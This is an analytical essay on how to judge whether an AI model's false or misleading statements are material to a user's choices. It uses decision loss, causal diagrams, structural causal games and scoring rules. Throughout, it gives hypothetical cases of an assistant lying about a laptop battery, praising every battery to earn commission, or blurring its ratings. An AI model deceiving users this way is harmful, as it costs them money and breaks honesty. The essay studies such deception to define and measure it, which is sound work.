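The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the neuroscientist Tali Sharot have a broader account, which *DriveStats* (2024) applies to feedback for drivers. People value information for its usefulness, for how it will make them feel, and for how well it serves the mental models they use often. Each person weights these three factors differently and avoids information when the total is negative.

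Suppose a user whose return period has ended asks whether their laptop's battery was already worn when they bought it, and no decision depends on the answer. If the assistant falsely says no, both tests give zero, although most people would say the assistant deceived the user.

One could try to save the tests by adding the wish to know to the user's utility, but that utility would have to depend on the user's belief being accurate. If it came from feeling informed, a lie would provide it as well as the truth does, and if it came from feeling good, a comforting lie might do better. If it does depend on accuracy, every false impression on the subject lowers the user's utility, whatever they do next. The tests then measure understanding rather than choices, like OpenAI's rule about omissions.

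### Judging the message or the topic

The impression test has an advantage as a test of deception because it depends on what the assistant wrote, and the value of information does not. Learning the battery's condition is worth 50 to a traveller whose credence starts at 0.75, whether the reply leaves it at 0.75, 0.76 or 0.9. If every inaccuracy about a valuable fact counted as material deception, a tiny miscalibration would count the same as a lie, and a cautious assistant would add too many qualifications to its replies. The impression test also identifies the worst row of the table, where the lie causes a loss of 170 and the fact is worth only 10. It is the better test for measuring the harm that a message has done through one known decision.

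The best argument for the fact test is that a speaker can apply it beforehand with less information. To predict whether a falsehood will change a user's choice, an assistant needs to know the honest belief, the induced belief and the user's threshold. For the fact test, it only needs to see that some plausible answer would change what this user should do, which is often obvious for a battery in a laptop someone is about to buy. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court resolved doubts about whether an omission was critical in favour of shareholders, partly because management controls what goes into the proxy statement. The same reasoning suits an assistant, which controls its reply to a user who cannot see what it has left out.

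False reassurance can also stop people from checking. Suppose there is no guarantee, but the shop will test the battery for 30 before the sale. At the honest belief of 0.75, testing first is worth 75 − 30 = 45, more than the 25 from buying at once. At 0.9, testing seems to be worth 60 and buying at once 70, so the user skips the test, which costs them 20 by the honest belief. The false impression, which seemed to change nothing, has cut their estimate of what the test result is worth from 50 to 20, less than the 30 the test costs.

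The impression test can detect this loss if the decision set includes the battery test. But the set then has to include every way the user might have found out more, such as reading reviews, asking a friend or asking the assistant again. An analyst who lists only "buy" and "do not buy" will record a loss of zero.

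## What can a causal diagram show about materiality?

To calculate a decision loss or the value of a fact, we need numbers for the user's beliefs and utilities, which an assistant seldom has. A causal diagram can sometimes show that a fact is immaterial without them. If nothing connects the colour of a laptop's case to anything the user cares about, the colour is immaterial whatever the numbers are.

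A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of that structure. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a graph with three kinds of node: facts, decisions and utilities. Its arrows represent causes and never lead round in a circle, and no arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision is an *information link*, which shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. For the laptop conversation, the arrows could be:

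| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Battery → message | The assistant has the service record and writes accordingly |
| Battery → utility | A worn battery makes the laptop worse for this user |
| Message → decision | The user reads the message before choosing |
| Colour → decision | The user sees the case in the shop's photograph |
| Decision → utility | Buying or not buying affects what the user ends up with |

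The missing arrows are also assumptions. No arrow runs from colour to utility, because this user doesn't care what the case looks like, and none runs from colour to the message, because the assistant writes the same thing about black and silver machines. For now the assistant follows a fixed rule, so the message counts as a fact and the user is the only decision-maker.

Following Shachter, Everitt and colleagues call an observation *material* if deleting its link to the decision lowers the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve, where a policy is a rule that turns what the user observes into a choice. Suppose good and worn batteries are equally likely and the message truthfully reports which this is. The traveller, who gains 100 from a good battery, buys only on a good report and so expects 0.5 × 100 = 50. Without the message, the best policy is not to buy, which yields 0,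 so the message is material. Without the photograph, the traveller can still expect 50, so the colour is not material.

### Open and closed paths

It is possible to reach the verdict on the colour without any of these numbers by using *d-separation*, a rule for reading off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another. Take two nodes and trace every path between them, following arrows in either direction. Whether a path is open depends on what the user already knows, and there are three cases for each node in the middle of a path:

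- In a *chain*, such as previous owner's habits → battery → utility, the path is open until the user learns the middle node. Once they know the battery's condition, the owner's habits tell them nothing more about how well the laptop will serve them.
- In a *fork*, such as message ← battery → utility, the path is also open until the user learns the middle node. The message is informative because the battery's condition lies behind both the message and the utility.
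- In a *collider*, two arrows meet, as they would at the message if both the battery and the colour influenced it. Here the path is closed unless the user knows the middle node or something that results from it.

A single closed node closes the whole path. Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is closed.

An observation is immaterial if it is d-separated from every utility the decision can affect when the decision and everything else the user observes are treated as known. The colour has two paths to the utility. The path colour → decision → utility is closed because the decision is known. The path colour → decision ← message ← battery → utility is open at the decision, which is a known collider, but closed at the message, which the user has read. The colour is therefore immaterial. For the message, the path message ← battery → utility is open because the user can't see the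 battery, so the test does not show that the message is immaterial.

The same procedure works for a fact the user does not observe. We can add an arrow from the battery to the decision, as if the user could inspect the battery, and test that arrow. The battery affects utility directly, with no node in between that could block the path, so learning its condition may have value. The message becomes immaterial in this altered graph because its path to utility runs through the battery, whose condition the user now knows. This is the graphical counterpart of the "total mix" idea in securities law, at least for a reader who already knows everything relevant.

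Adding an arrow can also make a fact material. Suppose the shop has too many black laptops, and the assistant praises the battery of every black laptop but praises a silver one's only if it is good. This adds an arrow from colour to message. The path colour → message ← battery → utility is then open, because the user has read the message, where the two arrows meet.

If a quarter of the machines are black and half of all batteries are good, a user who reads praise without seeing the colour should put the probability of a good battery at 0.8 and buy. That policy is worth 25 overall. A user who also sees the colour can discount praise for black machines and buy only praised silver ones, which is worth 37.5. Seeing the colour is therefore worth 12.5 to a user who doesn't care about colour, purely because of how the assistant writes its messages.

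### Reacting to a fact and benefiting from it

A fact may influence a choice even when learning it would have no value. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. In this example, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

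The d-separation test shows that gender is immaterial, because the only path from gender to accuracy runs through the prediction. The high school is material, because it influences the grade and the model does better by using it. Also giving the model the student's race would have no value, because race is connected to the grade only through the school, which the model already knows.

Yet every accurate model of this kind responds to race. If a student's race had been different, their school might have been different too, and with it the predicted grade. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision. The graphical test first deletes every information link that d-separation shows to be useless. A response incentive is possible if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains,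 as it does for race but not for gender.

They also consider a redesign in which the model cannot see the school. The response incentive on race disappears, but race gains value of information, because a model that learned a student's race could use it to guess the quality of their schooling.

The distinction between value of information and response incentives affects how a materiality test should be worded. Suppose the laptop shows its battery health and the user has looked. The previous owner's habits caused the wear, so the user would have chosen differently *if the owner had behaved differently*. They would not have chosen differently *if they had known how the owner behaved*, because they can already see the result. An assistant that misdescribes those habits to this user hasn't affected their best choice. Materiality depends on whether knowing a fact would change the user's choice,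 so value of information is the right concept for it. A test based on response incentives would count the owner's habits as material.

### What the test can prove

If d-separation shows that an observation is immaterial, the result holds for every set of probabilities and every utility function the graph allows. It applies to both the traveller who dreads a worn battery and the desk user who barely notices one, so the assistant does not need to know which of them it is talking to.

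If the test does not show that an observation is immaterial, it follows only that some decision problem with the same arrows makes the observation material. The desk user's diagram has the same arrows as the traveller's, so the test does not show that the message is immaterial, even though it is immaterial to the desk user, who buys in either case. The test can therefore show that an observation is immaterial or possibly material, but not that it is material.

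Still, no test based on the graph alone could do better for a single decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that whenever d-separation fails to show that an observation is immaterial, there is a decision problem on that graph in which the observation is material. This property is called *completeness*. The proof has to show more than a statistical relation between the observation and the utility, because such a relation need not change the best attainable result. The researchers point out that an attempted proof from 1999 showed only the relation.

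Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) explain the construction in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. In the simplest case, the observation is a coin toss, and the decision-maker earns 1 for calling it correctly and 0 otherwise. They always earn 1 with the observation, but can expect only 0.5 without it. If the path contains colliders, the problem uses a row of hidden coins instead, and each collider reveals only whether two neighbouring coins match. The decision-maker has to call the last coin. They can work it out from the matches if they also see the first coin, but otherwise they can only guess.

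In practice the test's main weakness is that its result depends on which arrows are drawn. "Every utility function the graph allows" means every function of the battery and the decision, so leaving out the arrow from colour to utility already assumes that the colour doesn't matter to this user. That is reasonable for one user who has told the assistant so. A developer writing rules for millions of strangers would have to include the arrow, since some of them will want a silver laptop, and the test would then no longer show that the colour is immaterial. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known and that the graph cannot show how strong an incentive is. The graph therefore cannot distinguish a fact worth 2 to the user from one worth 200.

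*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) also measures information without relying on particular payoffs. Its measure is the largest factor by which the information can raise the decision-maker's result, across all possible payoffs. This gives more detail than a yes or no, but it is still a worst case, and it would give the traveller and the desk user the same score.

### Several decisions, and forgetting

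Buying a laptop usually takes more than one decision, as the user may first decide whether to pay for a battery test and then whether to buy. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that a version of the graphical test is complete for many such problems. This version deletes useless information links one at a time, because deleting one can make another useless. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. Observing a fact can be material exactly when its link remains in that graph.

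Their proof applies to *soluble* graphs, in which the decision-maker can work out the best rule for a later choice without knowing what rules they followed earlier. Graphs in which the decision-maker remembers all past observations and choices are soluble, as are some in which they forget. The proof does not cover the value of remembering one's own earlier decision. For instance, if a first choice affects the outcome and a second choice follows it, remembering the first doesn't help, though the graph suggests it might, because the decision-maker can settle on the best first choice in advance and so already knows what it was.

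Memory matters more if the first choice depended on something the person has since forgotten. On Monday, a user reads a conversation about two laptops, sees which one has the good battery, and stars it. By Friday they have forgotten which battery was good and would have to guess if they couldn't see the star. Carey and colleagues analyse a graph with this structure, in which observing the earlier decision raises the best attainable reward from 0.5 to 1.

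For decision-makers who forget in this way, the best available test is Lee and Bareinboim's from 2020. It shows that an observation is immaterial when several conditions hold together. Carey and colleagues prove that the first condition is necessary in the following sense. If it fails throughout a graph, and the simpler rules identify no immaterial observations there either, then every observation in the graph is material in some decision problem. They could not prove the same of the remaining conditions, because decision-makers can pass information to themselves by unexpected routes. In one of their graphs, two intermediate choices each look uninformative, but the person can compare them to recover the missing fact, and so never needs to observe it. Whether the 2020 test is complete was still an open question in 2024, and no later proof seems to have settled it.

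This gap matters little when the test is used to judge materiality. The simple rules still hold when people forget, so an observation that is d-separated from the outcome is still safe to ignore. It is uncertain whether some other observations could be safely ignored too.

### A missing message and a false one

Deleting a link represents withholding a message. In Shachter's definition, the user knows they have no message and makes the best choice they can without it. When an assistant lies, the link stays in place, but the message the user reads does not match the battery's condition. If good and worn batteries are equally likely, the traveller's expected utility is as follows.

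| How the assistant writes | User trusts the message | User knows the assistant's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful report | 50 | 50 |
| No message | 0 | 0 |
| "Good" every time | −50 | 0 |
| Opposite of the truth | −100 | 50 |

This user loses 50 if the assistant withholds its report. A user who trusts the assistant loses 100 if it always praises and 150 if it reverses its report. But a user who knows which rule the assistant follows does no worse with constant praise than with silence, and can recover the honest report from a reversed one. The harm of a lie therefore depends on the user's mistaken belief about how the assistant writes its reports, and removing a link from the diagram cannot represent that belief.

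Shachter's definition can classify a message as immaterial even when a lie in it would harm the user. If the laptop displays its battery health, a user who checks the display loses nothing without the message. But a user in a hurry may read only the message and, if it is false, buy a worn machine. The definition misses this harm because it compares the best policy with the message to the best policy without it, and the hurried user follows neither.

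The causal model underneath the diagram can represent a lie, though. Everitt and colleagues give each fact a function that determines its value from its causes and some random input, so one function can be replaced while the rest stay the same. If we replace the assistant's actual way of writing with an honest one, keep the battery, the random inputs and the user's way of responding to messages fixed, and the user's decision changes, then the assistant's message has caused a choice change. This is the impression test in causal form, and unlike d-separation, it requires knowing how the user responds.

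### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

So far the assistant has had no goals of its own. *Structural causal games* extend the diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. The message then becomes the assistant's decision, and the assistant might have a utility node for, say, commission on the sale. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use these games to define deception without making claims about what goes on inside an AI system. They start from a philosophical definition on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold, and translate each part into behaviour:

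- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false.
- An agent *intends* to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted otherwise had the effect already been secured.
- A signaller *deceives* a target about a proposition if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

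In their main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees only this action, then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 if it is not attacked, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats, so no attack ever happens.

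When the signaller is weak, the target acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target has a false belief. The signaller defends in order to prevent an attack, since it would have retreated if it had been safe anyway. It does not "believe" that it is strong, because it defends whatever its type. All the conditions for deception hold, although the target's probability of facing a strong opponent stays at 0.9. The signaller deceives the target with a signal that reveals nothing, which fits the earlier argument for comparing the user with someone who got an honest answer.

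Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate these definitions from a longer paper by Ward and others, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Here too, an agent believes a claim only if it would have acted differently on observing that the claim was false. This builds a materiality condition into the definition of belief. Suppose an assistant tells the desk user that a worn battery is as good as new. The desk user would buy the laptop in any case, so under this definition they do not "believe" the claim and the assistant has not deceived them, even if they repeat it to a friend with complete confidence.

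The condition also differs from the impression test because it compares the user's choice with what they would have chosen had they known the truth, not with what they would have chosen after an honest answer. Take the traveller whom praise moves from 0.75 to 0.9 with no decision loss, and suppose the battery is worn. They would not have bought it had they known, so they have a false belief by Ward and colleagues' definition, and the assistant has deceived them if it praises every battery to secure the sale. In this respect the definition is closer to the fact test.

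This definition of belief can also assign people strange beliefs. A traveller who thinks a battery is 60% likely to be good will not buy the laptop. They would have bought it had they known the battery was good, and they act as they would if they knew it was worn, so under the definition they "believe" it is worn. If the shop sells a guarantee, a traveller who thinks the battery is 70% likely to be good buys the laptop with the guarantee. They would not do this if they knew the battery's condition, whether good or worn. Under the definition, they therefore have no belief about the battery and nobody can deceive them about it, even though an honest answer of 50% would have saved them 5. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may be less precise than a continuous measure, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs.

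Ward and colleagues build the definition this way because they argue that, where agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour, what matters is which propositions an agent acts on, a state philosophers call acceptance. The definition also separates deception from error. If a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99% accurate miscalls a ball in good faith, the player ends up with a false belief, but the umpire shares it and so has not deceived anyone. Any decision loss to the player is the same as if the umpire had lied, so honest mistakes can also be material.

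An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), uses definitions that do not refer to beliefs. It calls a policy truthful about a variable if the target acts just as it would if it could observe that variable. An incentive to deceive requires the target to act differently. The paper proves that no one has an incentive to signal a variable the target already observes, as with the message to a user who can see the battery. The definition of truthfulness is simple and covers silence as well as speech, but it counts the false report to the desk user as truthful, since that user would have bought the laptop after any report.

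Whether the desk user has a belief about the battery also depends on which decisions the analyst includes in the diagram. If the diagram includes the friend's question and the desk user wants to answer it correctly, they would have answered differently had they known the truth. They then count as having a false belief, and the assistant may count as having deceived them, even though its message and the user's state of mind are the same as before.

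The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as signals that systematically induce false beliefs, and requires that these beliefs alter the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. The requirement that the signaller benefit is narrower than decision loss, since it excludes a false impression that costs the user money and gains the assistant nothing. But because the definition separates belief from action, an analyst can use it to say that the desk user has a false belief about the battery that makes no difference to the purchase.

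## What can be said when the user's options and preferences are unknown?

To draw a causal diagram, we have to know what decision the user faces and which facts they care about, and an assistant often knows neither. Someone who asks how long a laptop's battery lasts may want to buy the laptop, sell it, or just win an argument, and their options and the consequences of a wrong answer differ in each case.

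### A bet between any two beliefs

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the battery is good and nothing if it is worn. A person who gives a good battery probability *p* should buy the ticket at any price below *p*. If the honest belief is 0.5 and the induced belief is 0.8, then at a price of 0.65 the misled user buys the ticket and an honestly informed user does not. The ticket is worth 0.5 under the honest belief, so the misled user overpays by 0.15.

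Such a price exists for any two different beliefs, however close. For 0.75 and 0.76 it could be 0.755. With more than two states, the beliefs must still disagree about the probability of at least one state, and the ticket can pay out if that state occurs. Every false impression is therefore material to some possible user. In an earlier example, the traveller lost nothing when praise moved their belief from 0.75 to 0.9. A pickier buyer, who gains only 50 from a good battery and loses 200 from a worn one, should buy only above 0.8, so the same praise lowers this buyer's expected payoff by 12.5.

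If a developer asks only whether a false impression *could* change somebody's choice, the answer is always yes. This test is an extreme version of the "might" standard that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *TSC*. A more useful answer requires some limit on what a user can lose, or some idea of which users are likely.

### The largest possible loss

Suppose we know only that the best outcome open to the user is at most *R* better than the worst. We can measure how far apart the two beliefs are by their *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With two states, this is the difference between the probabilities they give to either state, so for 0.5 and 0.8 it is 0.3.

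The decision loss is U(best(*h*) | *h*) − U(best(*i*) | *h*). Adding and subtracting the same terms splits it into three parts:

[U(best(*h*) | *h*) − U(best(*h*) | *i*)] + [U(best(*h*) | *i*) − U(best(*i*) | *i*)] + [U(best(*i*) | *i*) − U(best(*i*) | *h*)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no option beats best(*i*) under *i*. Each of the outer brackets compares the expected utility of a single option under the two beliefs. Going from one belief to the other shifts a total probability of TV between states, and each unit of probability shifted changes the option's expected utility by at most *R*. So each outer bracket is at most *R* × TV, and

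decision loss ≤ 2*R* × TV

In the laptop example the outcomes run from −200 to +100, so *R* is 300 and the bound is 2 × 300 × 0.3 = 180. The traveller's loss is only 50. Not buying is worth 0 in either state, so one of the outer brackets is zero and the bound falls to 90. The remaining gap is due to the traveller's threshold of 2/3. A user with the same range of outcomes and a threshold just below 0.8 would lose almost 90.

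Some users can lose the full 180. Suppose exactly one of two laptops has a good battery, and the user must take one of them. An honest answer would make them 80% sure that the first one does, but the assistant's message leaves them just under 50% sure, so they take the second. Given the 80% belief, the first laptop has an expected value of 40 and the second −140, a difference of 180.

The bound can show that a message is safe. If a developer will accept a loss of up to 5 and *R* is 300, any message that leaves the user within 5/600 of the honest belief, or about 0.8 of a percentage point, is safe for every user with those stakes. A message that fails this check may still be harmless, as praise is to the desk user. Using the bound also requires some knowledge of preferences, because *R* depends on them. For a user who will run a medical device off the laptop and has 100 times as much at stake,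 the margin shrinks to less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

### The average over many bets

A worst-case rule judges every case by its effect on the most vulnerable user imaginable. An alternative is to average over users. Suppose the ticket's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the user's beliefs are again 0.5 and 0.8. The user's choice changes only if the price is between those beliefs, which has probability 0.3. Across those prices, the loss is spread evenly from 0 to 0.3 and averages 0.15. The expected decision loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, which is half the square of the difference between the beliefs.

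As the error shrinks, the expected loss falls faster than the probability of a choice change. If the message had left the user at 0.65 instead of 0.8, the probability of a choice change would have halved to 0.15, but the expected loss would have fallen to a quarter, 0.01125. At 0.51 the expected loss is 0.00005, which is 900 times smaller than at 0.8. Small errors about the battery change a fair number of choices, but mostly those of people who were close to indifferent.

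The square comes from the geometry of decision loss. If we plot each option's expected utility against the probability that the battery is good, each option gives a straight line, and the upper edge of these lines shows the best the user can do at each belief. For the traveller, this edge is flat at 0 up to 2/3 and then rises with a slope of 300. At a belief of 0.8 the traveller buys, so they are on the rising line. Extended back to the honest belief of 0.5, that line reaches −50, while the edge is at 0. The decision loss is the gap between them, which is 50.

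Such a gap is called a *Bregman divergence*: the distance, at one point, between a convex curve and a line that touches the curve at another point. Frankel and Kamenica prove that every decision loss has this form, and that every Bregman divergence on beliefs is the loss in some decision problem. Evenly spread ticket prices produce a smooth curve whose gaps are half the squared difference between the two beliefs.

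They also explain why a plain distance cannot be a decision loss. On average, the total value of what a person learns should not depend on the order in which they learn it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the battery is good, then finds out for certain. Their belief moves by 0.5. If they first hear a hint that takes them to 0.75 or 0.25, and then the truth, the moves add up to 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 on average, so the same facts would count for more when learned in two steps. With squared differences, the average total is 0.25 either way.

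Frankel and Kamenica show that when a question has two possible states, every decision is equivalent to a bundle of tickets. When the shop sells the battery guarantee, the traveller's problem is equivalent to 150 tickets priced at about 0.53 and another 150 priced at 0.8. A message that raises the traveller's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 costs 150 × 0.033 ≈ 5 on the cheaper tickets and 150 × 0.3 = 45 on the more expensive ones, for a total of 50, as before. Developers who do not know what decisions their users face can therefore describe their uncertainty as a set of weights on ticket prices.

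Statisticians had already reached this result by studying forecasting. A *scoring rule* assigns a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is *strictly proper* if forecasters expect the smallest penalty only when they report the probabilities they believe. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gives a method for comparing forecasters that covers, as special cases, both the proper scoring rules and comparisons based on any simple choice between two options.

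Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the connection through a woman who does not yet know what she will use her belief about rain for. She may have to decide about an umbrella, a picnic or a wager. For each threshold *q* between 0 and 1, let *m*(*q*) be how likely she is to face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. Her expected loss from holding belief *x* is then

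- the integral of (1 − *q*)*m*(*q*) from *x* to 1, if it rains
- the integral of *q* *m*(*q*) from 0 to *x*, if it does not

This pair is always a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if *m* is positive almost everywhere, that is, if she gives some weight to every range of thresholds. With equal weights it is half the *Brier score*, which is the squared error of the forecast. In the battery example, someone whose belief is 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.17 from acting on 0.8 and 0.125 from acting on 0.5. The difference is the 0.045 found above.

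Setting *m*(*q*) to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) gives the most weight to decisions with thresholds near 0 or 1 and produces the logarithmic score. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The spherical score comes from a weight that peaks at 0.5.

The choice of weights can change which of two messages counts as more harmful. For example, one message might move a user from an honest probability of 0.5 to 0.8, and another might move a user from an honest 0.8 to 0.99. With equal weights, the loss from the first is about 2.5 times the loss from the second (0.045 against 0.018). With logarithmic weights, the loss from the second is nearly twice the loss from the first (0.43 against 0.22), because the user at 0.99 would take bets that are safe only for someone almost certain.

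Levinstein argues that the right weights vary by subject. Most decisions about rain depend on whether it is more likely than not, so the spherical score is a good approximation. For the chance that your house burns down this year, 0.01 and 0.0001 lead to very different decisions about insurance, so the logarithmic score fits better. Even there, that score fails for extremely small probabilities, since one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same decisions.

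### Ratings that any user can act on

Another way to protect unknown users is to check whether an assistant's ratings are calibrated, which requires seeing many of its answers. Suppose the assistant rates each battery with a percentage. It is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the batteries it rates at 80% turn out to be good. Someone who knows only the rating should then treat it as the probability that the battery is good, and acting on that belief is the best they can do with that information, whatever their options and utilities.

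If only half of the batteries rated at 80% are good, then by the ticket argument some user loses by taking the rating at face value. Calibration is therefore exactly the condition under which all users, whatever their preferences, can take the ratings at face value. Testing for it requires only the ratings and the outcomes, not facts about the users.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it compares the user with someone who knows only the rating, not with someone who got an honest answer. Suppose the assistant has the service records, and half of the shop's machines have a 90% chance of a good battery while the other half have a 50% chance. If it rates all of them at 70%, it is perfectly calibrated. The traveller buys whichever machine they ask about, and each purchase from the weaker half has a decision loss of 50. An assistant that earned commission would have a reason to blur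 its ratings this way.

A scoring rule that uses the honest belief as its baseline does penalize the blurring. With evenly spread ticket prices, each of these ratings is 0.2 from the honest belief, which gives an average loss of 0.02. Calibration also cannot settle whether a particular reply was misleading. Schervish describes it as a long-run property of forecasts, and therefore unsuitable for comparing forecasters in the present.

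### Harm to every user of a kind

Often a developer can't put weights on thresholds but does know what sort of choice the user faces. In the slides *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) defines one belief as more damaging than another for a class of users if nobody in the class does better with it and somebody does worse. His 2020 definition of damage compared the messages a speaker could have sent. In the slides he compares beliefs directly and judges each choice by what it yields in the true state. Decision loss is calculated under the honest belief instead, and the two approaches agree when an honest answer would leave the user certain of the truth.

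Beliefs become harder to rank once there are more than two states, so suppose the battery may be good, worn, or swollen and a fire risk. In each of four cases, Sobel pairs a class of users with a definition of "more deceptive" that mentions only beliefs, and the two rankings coincide:

- For users with any preferences at all, one belief is more deceptive than another if the better belief is a mixture of the worse one and certainty about the truth. He calls this *strong deception*.
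- For users who accept or reject an offer and agree on which states make it acceptable, the worse belief gives too much probability to the acceptable states when the truth is not among them, or too little when it is.
- For users with one right option in each state, who gain nothing from any other option, the worse belief lowers the odds of the truth against at least one other state and raises them against none.
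- For users with logarithmic preferences, the worse belief gives the truth less probability. An example is someone who divides a budget among the states and whose utility is the logarithm of the share they put on the true one.

Suppose the battery is worn, and a vague answer leaves the user thinking there is a 30% chance it is good, a 50% chance it is worn and a 20% chance it is swollen. The table compares four other replies with that answer. The accept-or-reject users are buyers who want the laptop only if the battery is good.

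| Reply | Good | Worn (true) | Swollen | Any preferences | Buy or not | One right option | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 30% | 28% | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| B | 50% | 35% | 15% | no ranking | worse | worse | worse |
| C | 60% | 30% | 10% | no ranking | worse | no ranking | worse |
| D | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | no ranking | worse | better | better |

Reply A moves the user directly away from the truth, that the battery is worn, and keeps the ratio of the probabilities of good and swollen at three to two. No user can gain from that. The user's belief after the vague answer is a mixture of their belief after A and certainty that the battery is worn. If a user would choose one option after A and a different one after the vague answer, the second option looked no better than the first after A, so it must be at least as good when the battery is worn.

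Reply C is less accurate than the vague answer by most people's standards, but it would help some users. Suppose an owner has three options: keep the battery, which is worth 10 if it is good; replace it, worth 40 if it is worn; or take it to a hazardous waste site, worth 110 if it is swollen. After the vague answer, the expected values of these options are 3, 20 and 22, so the owner makes a needless trip to the waste site. After reply C they are 6, 12 and 11, so the owner correctly replaces the battery. Reply C lowers the probability that the battery is worn, which is the truth, but it lowers the probability that it is swollen proportionally more.

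In reply D, the assistant truthfully adds that the battery is not swollen, and the user rules out that state. This raises the user's probability for the true state, a worn battery, from 50% to 62.5%, but it also raises their probability for a good battery from 30% to 37.5%. A buyer who gains 200 from a good battery and loses 100 otherwise will buy if the probability of a good battery is above one third, so the extra fact persuades them to buy a laptop with a worn battery. A true statement can therefore improve the user's belief by the logarithmic measure and still cause a bad purchase.

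Sobel concludes that the less we know about a listener's preferences, the fewer pairs of beliefs we can rank. The table fits this conclusion. If preferences are logarithmic, we can rank any two beliefs that assign different probabilities to the truth. Under strong deception, we can rank only beliefs that lie on a straight line with the truth, which Sobel's 2020 article already described as unusual when there are more than two states.

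This pattern does not always hold, because his definition of damage also requires that somebody does strictly worse. If the battery is worn and the only possible user is the traveller, beliefs of 0.75 and 0.9 in a good battery both lead to the same purchase, so neither is more damaging. If the pickier buyer with a threshold of 0.8 may also be reading, 0.9 is worse, because it would lead that buyer to purchase and 0.75 would not. Adding users to the class can therefore make a harmless difference between beliefs harmful, as well as create disagreements about which belief is better.

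Sobel suggests choosing the definition of deception according to whether the consumer is deciding whether to buy, which product to buy, or how much to buy. When the decision is how much to buy and the truth is the lowest state, deception means shifting probability towards higher states. One example is Kellogg's claim that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The FTC objected that half of the children in the study had shown no increase. Sobel identifies the damage as buying too much cereal. When a regulator knows nothing about the decision, strong deception is the conservative definition to use.

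The slides state these results without proofs. The 2020 article contains versions of two of them, for users with any preferences and for users with one right option per state, and in it Sobel anticipated a family of similar definitions. UC Irvine's *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), announcing a later talk, describes the same programme, but no full paper seems to have followed. The accept-or-reject and logarithmic results deserve a little more caution until one does, although readers can check them by hand in small cases like the one above.

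### Materiality and accuracy

Materiality does not necessarily reduce to accuracy when we know nothing about the user, though strictly proper scoring rules are the best evidence that it does. If every threshold has some weight, the expected decision loss is zero only when the induced belief equals the honest one. A developer who wants no expected loss therefore has to aim for accurate beliefs, even though the loss is defined by the user's choices.

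The argument is sound within its limits, but "accuracy" here is a summary of decisions. Levinstein contrasts his approach with a school in epistemology that holds that only accuracy makes a belief good, whatever anyone does with it. That school relies on proper scoring rules, but struggles to explain why only those rules count as measures of accuracy and which of them to use. Levinstein answers both questions by looking at the decisions a person expects to face. A developer who uses the Brier score to measure an assistant's errors therefore assumes that users' thresholds are evenly spread and their stakes equal.

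The weights also differ by topic. Levinstein points out that people are much more likely to act on a belief about rain than on one about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so an overall score should give the belief about rain more weight. An assistant that knows nothing about a particular user can still use this kind of general knowledge about people. It can treat a false impression about a battery as more serious than an equally large one about the colour of the charging cable, though there is no reason to do this under a pure measure of accuracy.

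A yes-or-no test of materiality fails when nothing is known about the user's options and preferences, because any false impression might change someone's choice. The line between material and immaterial therefore has to be a limit on expected loss, which the developer must choose. With evenly spread thresholds and 300 at stake, moving a user's probability from 0.5 to 0.51 causes an expected loss of 0.015, while moving it to 0.8 causes one of 13.5. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to lengthen its answer to avoid the smaller loss.

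The averages leave out some of what users care about. Levinstein assumes for simplicity that people place no direct value on their beliefs, which excludes curiosity and the wish not to be fooled. For the user who asks about the battery only after the return period has ended, averaging over unknown decisions does assign a loss to a false answer, since the user might yet write a review or buy from the same shop again. But the loss is small if those decisions are unlikely, and would be zero if the assistant could be sure that the user would never act on the answer.

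## How can the effect on real users' choices be estimated?

Evenly spread thresholds are an assumption for when the developer doesn't know who the users are. A developer who knows something about them can instead estimate how their thresholds are actually distributed, and needs bounds that hold for any preferences only when such an estimate isn't possible.

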